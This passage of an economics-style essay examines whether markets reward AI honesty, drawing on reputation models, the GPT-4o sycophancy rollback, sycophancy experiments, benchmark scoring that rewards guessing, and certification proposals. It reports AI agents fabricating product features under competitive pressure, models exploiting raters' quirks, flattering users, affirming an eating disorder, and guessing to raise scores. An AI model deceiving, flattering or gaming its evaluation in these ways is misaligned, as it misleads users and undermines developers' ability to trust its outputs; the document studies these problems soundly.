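Even when a falsehood comes to light, users may blame someone other than the developer. McGraw Hill's *The Business Risks of Agentic AI* (2026) describes two court cases. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge for filings that contained fabricated case citations. Lawyers for Mike Lindell, the head of MyPillow, were fined over documents with more than two dozen mistakes, including cases that did not exist. The judge held that lawyers must make sure their arguments rest on real law, whether or not they use AI. That rule seems sensible for lawyers, but it means that even a fully exposed falsehood can do the AI's developer little harm.

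Developers also replace their models every few months, and a single user needs far longer than that to tell two fairly good models apart. By the time she has evidence of a problem, the developer can say the new version fixes it, and she would have to start again to check.

### A market where users leave after one hallucination

*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models a market that depends on this kind of reputation. Firms buy answers from large AI models and can spend money checking them before reselling them. Users can't see how much a firm checks. They pay a fixed price per period and leave for good as soon as they receive a hallucination. A careful firm still loses some customers this way, but fewer than a careless one.

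The price has to cover the cost of checking plus a markup that makes checking worthwhile. The formula for the markup is the same as the false-blame condition if the gain from dishonesty, *g*, is the money saved by not checking, *d* is the hallucination rate without checks, and *f* is the rate with them. In the paper's numerical example, 20 per cent of unchecked answers are hallucinations and δ is 0.95. If checking halves this rate, the markup must be about 1.5 times the cost of checking.

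Firms in the model do no checking if future business has no value to them. If future business is valuable enough, they check more as the share of users with a lot at stake rises. Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that fields such as law and medicine will get more carefully checked AI services and pay more for them. In their example, once such users make up about a quarter of the market, firms also switch to a more expensive AI model that hallucinates less.

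This result is encouraging, but it assumes that users notice every hallucination. If they noticed only one in ten, the markup would have to rise from about 1.5 to about 6.3 times the cost of checking. In law and medicine the stakes are high, but clients are badly placed to notice errors, so it isn't clear that these fields would get the most checking. Errors in court filings are more likely to be noticed because opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to look up the citations, but a patient who asks a chatbot about her symptoms has no opposing party to check the answer.

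### Bad reputation

In the cases so far, a concern for reputation has at worst been too weak to keep a developer honest, but it can also do harm. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a case in which a car mechanic's wish to look good destroys all the value of the service. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) sets out the argument step by step. The numbers below are illustrative.

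Every car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. He is honest and wants what his customers want, but they think there is a 1 per cent chance that he is a crook who replaces every engine. They can see his past repairs but not whether the cars needed them. The right repair is worth 1 to a customer and the wrong one is worth −2. If she expects an honest mechanic to do the right repair, she stays away only when she thinks the chance of a crook is more than two thirds.

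A crook always replaces the engine and an honest mechanic does so half the time, so each new engine doubles the odds that the mechanic is a crook. After eight in a row, the chance that he is a crook passes two thirds and customers stay away for good. An honest mechanic who has replaced seven in a row because all seven cars needed it will therefore lose his customers if he replaces one more. If the next car also needs an engine, he will be tempted to do a tune-up instead. That is bad for the customer, but it proves the mechanic is honest, because a crook would never do a tune-up.

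The next customer can work this out. She expects a tune-up whatever is wrong with her car, so she doesn't come, and seven engine replacements in a row are enough to ruin him. The same reasoning then applies after six, after five, and so on back to the start. The most an honest mechanic can earn falls towards zero as he becomes more patient, because a patient mechanic cares more about how he looks to future customers. In the reputation condition, by contrast, patience made honesty more attractive.

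A model that answers "I don't know" is in a similar position. An honest model does this when it doesn't have the answer, but a weak or evasive one may do it all the time, and the user usually can't tell whether the question was too hard. Each "I don't know" makes the model look a little worse, so its developer is tempted to train it to guess instead, which is the equivalent of the unnecessary tune-up. Users who expect this have less reason to believe a confident answer, even when the model does have the answer.

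People in expert roles do seem to behave like this. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 300 people played experts or customers. Skilled experts diagnosed a problem correctly 75 per cent of the time and unskilled ones 50 per cent. Customers could not see who was skilled, but they could recognise individual experts and return to the ones they liked. After ten rounds, some groups of experts could rent an algorithm that raised either type's accuracy to 90 per cent if used properly. Skilled experts were much less likely than unskilled ones to rent it.

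In other groups, experts could pay to raise their own skill to the same level, and the two types invested about equally. A second experiment suggests that some skilled experts avoided the algorithm because they thought customers would take its use as a sign of low skill. The difference between the types disappeared when there was no future business to protect. Users might similarly think a model is less capable if it is careful enough to look up an answer or refer them to a doctor.

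Customers can also punish an honest verdict because it is unwelcome. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* examines vehicle emission inspections in California, where drivers were 30 per cent more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Reputation therefore gave these firms a reason to pass cars that should have failed.

Ely and colleagues show that the problem persists even when customers can see how the repairs turned out, provided the mechanic's diagnosis is sometimes wrong. If a car still won't start after getting a new engine, the mechanic may have been honest but mistaken. By the same logic, publishing which of a model's answers proved correct would not be enough to protect an honest but fallible model.

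However, the collapse depends on conditions that AI only partly meets. It happens only if suspicious customers stay away, which leaves the mechanic no chance to show that he is honest. Many people will keep using a chatbot whatever its reputation, so it will continue to build a record. Ely and colleagues mention such naive customers as one reason people still employ advisers. The collapse also does not happen if customers think the expert is likely enough to be unconditionally honest, or if he can do something visibly honest that a crook would not.

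A user can also better judge what a model's "I don't know" means by asking it questions she can already answer. She can tell that the model is not weak if it solves a hard problem, and that it is guessing if it confidently names her neighbour's cat. Bad reputation therefore seems unlikely to destroy the market for honest models. Pressure to guess is more plausible, because it requires only that some users think less of a model each time it declines to answer.

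### Complaints become rarer as trust grows

A good reputation may make dishonesty less likely to be detected. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated an online marketplace in which AI agents write product listings and compete for buyers. Under competitive pressure, the agents fabricated product features at rates of 63 to 80 per cent, even when instructed to be honest. *Toolflation* (2026) describes similar behaviour in a market for software tools, where selling agents given only a neutral instruction inflated their claims about their own tools.

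The marketplace's operator can't check the listings and sees only complaints. Complaints from misled buyers correspond to *d*, and mistaken complaints from satisfied buyers correspond to *f*. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so misled buyers are less likely to complain about them. In their simulation, the same false claim draws about 4.6 times as many complaints when the seller has the lowest rating as when it has the highest.

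That figure is assumed rather than measured, but it fits the rule that users have less reason to check answers they expect to be right. If the probability of catching a trusted AI developer fell by the same factor, from 0.5 to about 0.11, the premium needed to keep it honest would rise from 0.22*g* to about 1.0*g*.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation in Markets* (2024) covers models of a related problem, in which a firm with a long run of good results can safely stop making an effort because one bad result would hardly change buyers' minds. This undermines the incentive to make an effort from the beginning, unless buyers can never be quite sure of the firm because there is always some chance that a different one has taken over the business. Frequent new AI models might preserve the incentive in the same way, since each one gives users a reason to check quality again. This is a point in favour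 of rapid replacement, although users who already trust the brand may not bother to check.

Yang and colleagues propose CARP, a rule for turning complaints into a seller's rating. It ignores complaints up to a level slightly above the normal rate of mistaken ones. Beyond that level, each complaint lowers a highly rated seller's rating by more than a poorly rated one's, to make up for the complaints that trusted sellers escape. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91 per cent under a strong flat penalty, 96 per cent under three standard rating rules, and 89 per cent under CARP without its allowance for mistaken complaints.

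The system works as long as misled buyers complain clearly more often than satisfied ones. When the two rates are nearly equal, the operator can't tell liars from honest sellers, just as no premium is enough when *d* equals *f*. Chatbot users also have no marketplace operator who sees all the complaints and sets the penalties. The simulation used older models as merchants, so its fabrication rates may not hold for current models.

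Losing sales did little by itself to make the agents more honest. They improved only when a short note, added after their rating fell, told them to reconsider whatever might have caused the drop. A version of the note that stayed in place reduced fabrication by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. An AI developer's managers presumably don't need such a note, but they need to be able to trace a loss of users to the dishonesty that caused it.

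### A few checkers for millions of users

The calculations above leave the value of *d* open, but it could be high even if the average user hardly ever checks anything. Suppose a dishonest model has a million users, and each has a one in 100,000 chance per year of catching it in a lie and publishing the evidence. On average, ten reports will appear each year, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99 per cent.

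Pooling reports also increases false blame. Suppose an honest model has a million users, and each has a one in a million chance per year of publishing a convincing but mistaken accusation. The chance of at least one such accusation in a year is 63 per cent. If users abandoned a developer at the first report, *d* would be almost 1, *f* would be 0.63, and the premium needed would be 2.0*g*, nine times the premium needed when users catch only half of dishonest developers and never blame an honest one.

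Users would do much better to count the reports, as CARP does with complaints. If they condemned a developer only after five reports in a year, they would catch about 97 per cent of dishonest developers and condemn fewer than one honest developer in 200. The premium needed would then be only 0.12*g*. On these assumptions, reputation would work very well even if the average user did almost no checking.

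For reputation to reward honesty, someone has to collect users' reports and remove duplicates, because a thousand copies of one screenshot are still a single report. Reporting also has to be easy. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) describe how eBay made it easier in 2008 for buyers to share bad experiences, a change they treat as an increase in the market's transparency. Users then have to act on the reports, and they may not if there are only a few. In an eBay study, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) were surprised to find that one or two negative reports had no effect on the prices new sellers received.

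The hardest requirement to meet is that dishonest models attract far more reports than honest ones. If users report every false statement, an honest but error-prone model could easily look worse than a dishonest but capable one. But a large collection of reports may reveal a pattern that no single answer shows. For example, if a model's mistakes about products nearly always favour those its developer sells, they are unlikely to be honest mistakes.

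A well-informed minority might also protect everyone else without publishing anything. *Bargains and Ripoffs* (Salop and Stiglitz, 1977) models shops that sell the same product to customers, only some of whom know which shops are cheap. If enough customers know, every shop has to charge the low price, and the uninformed pay it too. Otherwise, some shops can charge more and stay in business by selling to uninformed customers, who choose at random.

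Honesty can earn a developer more than dishonesty if enough users are informed about it. The developer whose model also writes code and letters earns 40 dollars a month per user if it is honest, and 55 from each user who stays if it is not. If informed users recognise the change at once and leave, dishonesty earns less than honesty when they make up more than 27 per cent of all users. Without the visible abilities, the margins are 10 and 25 dollars and the share rises to 60 per cent, so an informed minority is not enough. Informed users also have to get the same answers as everyone else, which they may not if the model adapts to each user.

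Business customers are the most likely members of such a minority. A bank that is choosing a model for thousands of staff can easily spend three weeks checking answers, and it may spend enough money to make the developer listen. It also expects to use the model for years, which helps with the bad reputation problem. Ely and Välimäki found that the losses in their model can be avoided when both customers and experts have long-run objectives. A bank has reason to put up with an "I don't know" today to find out whether it can trust the model later.

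A business's tests of a model protect ordinary users only if those users rely on the same model and the tests cover the kind of honesty they need. A bank that measures how accurately a model extracts figures from contracts learns little about what the model would tell a worried patient. Some businesses may not even want the honesty their own customers would want. A retailer choosing a model to answer questions on its website might do better with one that slightly oversells its products, and its tests would then reward the developer of a less honest model.

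## What users' choices reward instead of honesty

Most users influence AI models without meaning to, by clicking a thumbs-up or coming back the next day. Developers train on some of these signals and use others to decide which version to release. Users who can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest will reward both equally, and the one that only looks honest is usually easier to produce.

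### From ratings to the next model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it further on examples of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

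Users also influence which version OpenAI releases. Before a launch, the company runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. If the new version does well, OpenAI releases it to everyone and can use their ratings in the next round of training.

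People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers often train a separate reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit this preference. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a model can then learn to exploit raters' quirks, so that its answers look better without being better.

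Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question but has a guess that is right 30 per cent of the time. Users give a thumbs-up, worth +1, to any answer that seems right and a thumbs-down, worth −1, to any error they catch. They don't rate "I don't know", so it scores 0. If users catch one error in ten, the guess gets a thumbs-up 93 per cent of the time and scores 0.86 on average. Training on these ratings will favour the guess unless users catch more than 71 per cent of errors. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments overruled faulty AI reasoning only about 20 per cent of the time.

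Buyers' choices can help turn a model into a lemon even if nobody at the developer wants this result or notices it before the launch.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one such case. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

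Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but in OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI added that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's own tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company chose to launch the update based on the users' approval despite the testers' impressions.

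Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which it supplied.

Users complained, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

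Because OpenAI changed several things at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal. The A/B test is firmer evidence for the argument because, whatever made the model sycophantic, the users who tried it approved, and their approval led OpenAI to release it.

OpenAI withdrew the update within days, far sooner than a user could have compared the error rates of two models, which is a point in favour of the market. But this sycophancy was unusually easy to spot, because a screenshot was enough to show the model praising a terrible idea. A milder version might have done just as well in the A/B test and drawn few complaints.

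### How users respond to flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models flatter people and how people respond. They tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved of the user's actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute, chosen because the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models still sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

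In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues then describe three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the community that they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o over eight rounds of live chat. The researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

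In the live chat, the flattering version was instructed to approve of whatever the user had done. People rated its responses 9 per cent higher for quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25 per cent more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. They trusted the model's ability 8 per cent more and its morals 9 per cent more. The moral trust score included ratings of whether the model was truthful and genuine and had integrity.

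Akerlof's buyers would choose a good car if they could recognise one. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that some AI users prefer the worse product, at least when they ask for personal advice. If so, better information might not be enough, because users would also have to want honest answers even when they dislike them.

The live chat doesn't show that people prefer flattery to honesty, because the other version was instructed to disapprove whatever the facts were, and some of its users had probably done nothing wrong. The experiments with imagined disputes are fairer because the critical reply matched the community's verdict, and participants still rated the flattering reply higher. None of the experiments included a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues say people often took neutral replies as approval, but a model that weighed both sides tactfully might have been as popular as the flattering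 one. The experiments also recorded what people intended to do after a single exchange, and flattery may lose its appeal over months of use.

The differences in ratings look modest, but an A/B test could easily detect them. Judging by the spread of answers in the live chat, about 165 users in each group would be enough to detect the difference in willingness to return, compared with the 1,140 checked answers per model in the earlier comparison of error rates. Users also give ratings for free, whereas someone has to check each answer for errors. A developer can therefore find out what users like much more quickly and cheaply than whether its model has become slightly less truthful.

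Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy and that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce it. Their experiments support the claim about incentives, but they did not study how developers respond to those incentives.

### Tests that reward guessing

Buyers who can't check answers themselves can look at benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare their models. A benchmark with known answers largely solves the problem of verification. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual scoring still rewards guessing. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

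The paper's explanation of hallucinations begins before any scoring. A model first learns to predict text, and it picks up patterns such as spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern. If the training text gives a person's birthday only once or never, the model has learned what a birthday looks like but has little basis for choosing the right date. The paper shows, for a simplified case, that the share of such facts a model gets wrong at this stage should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, it should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

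Later training can teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used this kind of scoring. The tenth graded answers on a scale, but under its criteria "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

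Their remedy is an old one from school exams, which is to subtract points for wrong answers. If an error costs *k* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 3/4, or 75 per cent. A model that is 80 per cent sure should answer, because it can expect 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. One that is 70 per cent sure can expect 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should say "I don't know". A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50 per cent and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for the 75 per cent threshold as 2.)

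This works because the examiner has the answers. Suppose users catch only a share *v* of wrong answers and accept the rest as correct. Guessing then has a positive expected score whenever (1 + *k*) × *v* × (1 − *p*) is less than 1. Even if users take off 3 points for each error they catch, they reward every guess, however wild, when they catch fewer than one error in four. Users who catch one in ten would have to take off 39 points per caught error to restore the 75 per cent threshold, and a thumbs-down button can't impose a penalty that large.

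*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gets far more wrong. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Incentives Drive AI Hallucinations, Calls for Scoreboard Overhaul* gives OpenAI's figures for wrong answers and refusals to answer, and the rest of this table is calculated from them.

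| Per 100 questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 52 | 1 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

A buyer who looks only at accuracy would choose o4-mini, which gives almost three times as many false answers as the other model. With either penalty, both models score below zero, so a model that refused every question would score higher.

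An experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows what a developer gives up by making its model more careful. Four models answered each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then compared its own two answers and said "I don't know" if they disagreed. The published scores imply these percentages of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
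|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed a third of Claude's false answers and about two thirds of the other models', but it made every model less accurate. A developer that competes on accuracy would therefore leave it out. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty they tried. At a penalty of zero, where refusing never improves a score, the models used their second attempt to choose the better of two answers.

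Kalai and colleagues call for this kind of open scoring in the main benchmarks, so that a model can guess only when guessing is harmless. They acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing otherwise.

Benchmarks are also only part of the problem. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's own guidelines rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Nothing forces the company to train for accuracy instead, but it has reason to if buyers compare models by accuracy. In that case, the underlying problem is the measure buyers use.

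### Whether the scoring has changed

In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of popular benchmarks still gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

The main exception among recent tests is AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched in November 2025. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50 per cent. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, cites Kalai and colleagues on how other tests reward guessing. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the first 40 models scored above zero.

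AA-Omniscience is a new test alongside the old ones, and Kalai and colleagues consider adding a new test insufficient. A developer that trains its model to decline to answer may score higher on AA-Omniscience but lower on every benchmark that counts a refusal as a failure.

The results let buyers see accuracy and guessing separately. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57 per cent of answers right, while Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17 per cent. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined. The blog Live in the Future puts GPT-5.5's rate at 86 per cent. If that is right, GPT-5.5 gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions and declined six, for a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 20. A model with 40 right answers and a hallucination rate of 17 per cent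 would score 30.

### Honesty that developers supply anyway

Kalai and colleagues report that hallucinations have become substantially less common since the early models. If developers cared only about ratings and accuracy, we would instead expect honesty to get worse, or at least not improve.

GPT-5-mini, for example, scored two points lower on accuracy than o4-mini but made about a third as many errors. The models differ in many ways, so its higher refusal rate may not result from a decision to put honesty first. OpenAI also published the error rates, which let it advertise the improvement. Still, a developer that wanted only the highest accuracy score would have trained the model to guess.

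Developers also differ more than a purely economic account would predict. The models with the lowest hallucination rates in April 2026 included Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and, at 25 per cent, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. Their makers faced much the same benchmarks and user ratings as everyone else, so these incentives leave developers considerable freedom. It is hard to tell from later figures whether models have improved since April, because Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

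Professional buyers could strengthen the incentive to be honest. A law firm that looks up every case a model cites catches nearly all the invented ones, and an invented case in a court filing harms the firm far more than an "I don't know". In the formula, both *v* and *k* are high, so the firm would reward a model that answers only when it is very sure. The firm can affect training if the developer collects its ratings or fears losing its business. Artificial Analysis describes hallucination as a barrier to relying on models and built a test for it, presumably because it expected some buyers to care. Evidence that buyers pay more for a model that hallucinates less would be much stronger.

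The evidence on sycophancy is less encouraging. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch. It also promised to treat hallucination and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had tested for those two problems mainly to track progress. The promised changes are sensible, but buyers can't observe how much effort OpenAI puts into them. Cheng and colleagues finished testing models in August 2025, too early to show whether the promises made much difference.

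Developers have made the clearest progress on short factual questions, because an answer key makes errors easy to count and developers can advertise a lower error rate. Personal advice has no answer key, and people who ask for it tend to give higher ratings to a model that takes their side. A developer that makes its model's advice more honest risks lower ratings and has little evidence of the improvement to show buyers, so honesty depends most on the developer's convictions in this area.

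## Published honesty scores and certificates

A developer that could prove its model was honest would not have to wait for users to find out. In the example at the start, the honest developer would make 5 dollars a month more per user than the dishonest one if users could tell their models apart, so honesty would be more profitable as long as the proof cost less than that. Economic theory predicts that, under certain conditions, all sellers except the worst will voluntarily reveal their quality.

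### Unravelling

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published this argument in 1981. Suppose ten developers each have one model, with honesty scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and users value each model at its score. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. It can also stay silent, but it can't publish a false score.

If ten developers with honesty scores of 10, 20, and so on up to 100 all publish nothing, users value every model at the average, 55. The five developers with scores of 60 or more would do better by publishing. Once they do, users know that a silent developer has at most 50, and they value its model at 30. The developers with 40 and 50 then publish, which lowers the average of the rest to 20, so the developer with 30 publishes, followed by the one with 20. Only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing, and users can infer its score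 from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling. It resembles the process Akerlof described, because in both cases the best sellers leave a group that buyers judge by its average. Here, however, they leave the group by revealing their quality and stay in the market.

The result can fail if proof is costly or if users misjudge developers that publish nothing. Suppose the proof costs each developer the equivalent of 22 points. The five best still publish, but the developer with 50 points would be left with 28, less than the 30 it gets by staying silent, so it and the four below it publish nothing. Those five also stay silent if the proof is free but users assume that a silent developer is about average. Users then overpay, because they value the silent developers' models at 55 when they are worth 30 on average.

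*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research and describes the same mix of success and failure in other markets. Makers of healthy foods tend to publish nutrition information voluntarily, while makers of unhealthy foods often don't. Prominent hygiene grades made restaurants cleaner and drew customers to the better ones. Public report cards in health care also changed how providers behaved, but some of the change was risk selection, in which providers favour patients likely to improve their figures.

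### Why silence is easy for AI developers

Grossman and Milgrom assume that a seller can prove the quality of its product. An AI developer can prove its model's test score, but it can't easily prove that the model is honest. A low score may only show that the model knows little, and a dishonest model can score well if the test gives it no reason to lie.

Silence also looks suspicious only if users believe the developer has something to reveal. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so it had no bad result to hide. If users can't tell an untested model from one that failed, a developer that expects a bad result has a reason not to run the test.

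Because there are many possible tests, a developer can publish the five on which its model does best, and hardly any users will know which others it might have run. Even a complete set of results may not apply to the next version of the model.

Cost is probably the smallest obstacle, since a company with billions in revenue could easily pay for the three weeks of checking needed to compare two fairly good models.

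### Certifiers and adjudicators

Outside bodies could provide some of the proof that developers can't. Evans and colleagues propose a certifier and an adjudicator. The certifier would examine a model before release and decide whether it met a standard of truthfulness. The adjudicator would hear complaints after release and decide whether a particular statement, or the model as a whole, had fallen short.

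Their standard prohibits only falsehoods that a model of its time should have recognised, so an adjudicator has to establish both what is true and what could reasonably be expected of a model. Suppose a model that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only UVB. The adjudicator first establishes what the hats do, then looks at what other sales models say about them. If nearly all the others would give a more truthful answer, which could be "I don't know", the claim was negligent.

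The accused model's limited capability doesn't count as an excuse, because accepting it would reward unscrupulous developers for releasing models that seemed weak. Comparing the accused model with other sales models doesn't work if they all have the same incentive to exaggerate. The adjudicator might then have to build its own model for comparison, which could be expensive.

For questions that experts can't settle, such as how minimum wages affect employment, Evans and colleagues suggest condemning only overconfident statements. That standard would let a model say almost anything if it added enough caveats, but they expect constant caveats to irritate users, who would then choose models that use fewer.

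| | Certification | Adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| When | Before release | After release, when someone complains |
| What the body needs to see | The whole model | Records of what the model said, and the context |
| What it has to be able to do | Judge a model's overall truthfulness and make sure the released model is the one that passed | Judge large numbers of statements and punish violations |
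| Main danger | Holding back new designs that certifiers can't yet evaluate | Censoring individual claims |

Certification addresses adverse selection by giving buyers the information they lack about which models are good, but on its own it does little to stop a developer from letting quality slip later. Adjudication works against this moral hazard by raising the probability of detection. Because the adjudicator compares the accused model with others, it should also be less likely than an angry user to punish an honest mistake.

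An adjudicator learns only of falsehoods that somebody has noticed. A tenant who never discovers that the model misread her lease has no reason to complain. A certifier that tests the model on leases with known meanings could catch such errors without a complaint.

Evans and colleagues also suggest organisations that would try to get released models to say false things and then publish the results, much as consumer groups test products. These organisations could catch a developer that had swapped the certified model for a worse one. They could also bring the adjudicator cases that no user had noticed.

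Certificates could be optional or compulsory. If they were optional, developers would seek them only if customers cared, and the certifier could revoke one if the model later proved untruthful. An optional certificate might also encourage unravelling, because users would only have to notice a missing certificate, instead of working out which of dozens of tests a developer had left out. If certificates were compulsory in, say, an app store or a whole industry, users could trust any model there without checking for a certificate. A badly designed standard would then do more damage, because no developer could avoid it.

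### An experiment with labelled AI systems

How much this information helps depends on what users do with it. Erlei and colleagues tested this with 330 people in a simulated market for AI systems. Each participant made 30 decisions, ten each on whether images of skin showed cancer, whether to approve loans, and whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each time, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and afterwards they learned whether the answer was right. A right answer earned 30 coins. The ten systems changed after every decision, so participants couldn't find a good one and keep using it.

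Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and lemons only 15 per cent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and the researchers didn't tell participants how many. The groups also received different amounts of information:

- With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names.
- With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy label. It was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons, which stood for systems that do well on benchmarks and badly in practice. A low label always meant a lemon.
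- With full disclosure, they saw both accuracy and the quality of the data behind each system, which was enough to identify every good one. The researchers tried this only with nine lemons, in a group of 30 people. The other six groups had 50 people each.

With six lemons in ten, the label should turn delegation from a losing choice into a winning one. Erlei and colleagues assumed that people deciding for themselves would be right 55 per cent of the time, which earns 16.5 coins per decision on average. A good system earns 27 and a lemon 4.5, so a system chosen at random earns

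0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5,

which is 3 coins less than deciding alone. Six of the ten systems have a high label, and four of those are good. Choosing one of the six earns

4/6 × 27 + 2/6 × 4.5 = 19.5,

which is 3 coins more than deciding alone.

| Lemons in ten | Gain from the accuracy label, in coins per ten decisions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 36.4 |
| 6 | 23.8 |
| 9 | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

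The label added about 1.2 right answers in ten when there were three lemons, and 0.8 when there were six. With nine lemons, three of the four systems with a high label were lemons, so even someone who used the label perfectly would have done better alone.

People with the label delegated about as often as people without it, but they chose better systems. Those without it learned little about the market in 30 rounds, although they found out immediately whether each answer was right. Participants overestimated the number of lemons and delegated too little when lemons were rare, and did the opposite when lemons were common.

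Full disclosure raised earnings by 91.4 coins per ten decisions, compared with no disclosure. Participants avoided the lemons but delegated only 57.7 per cent of their decisions, even though they could always find a system that was right nine times in ten. They earned about a fifth less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. A developer therefore can't assume that users who know its model is good will rely on it, or pay for it accordingly.

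The experiment favoured labels in some ways. Nobody could fake or withhold one, and the lemons were worse than almost any real product. On a yes-or-no question, a system that is right 15 per cent of the time does worse than a coin toss, and a user who did the opposite of what it advised would be right 85 per cent of the time. Avoiding lemons would be worth less if they were more accurate. Prices were also fixed and the sellers were simulated, so the results don't show whether labels would lead developers to build better models.

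### When only some users understand a certificate

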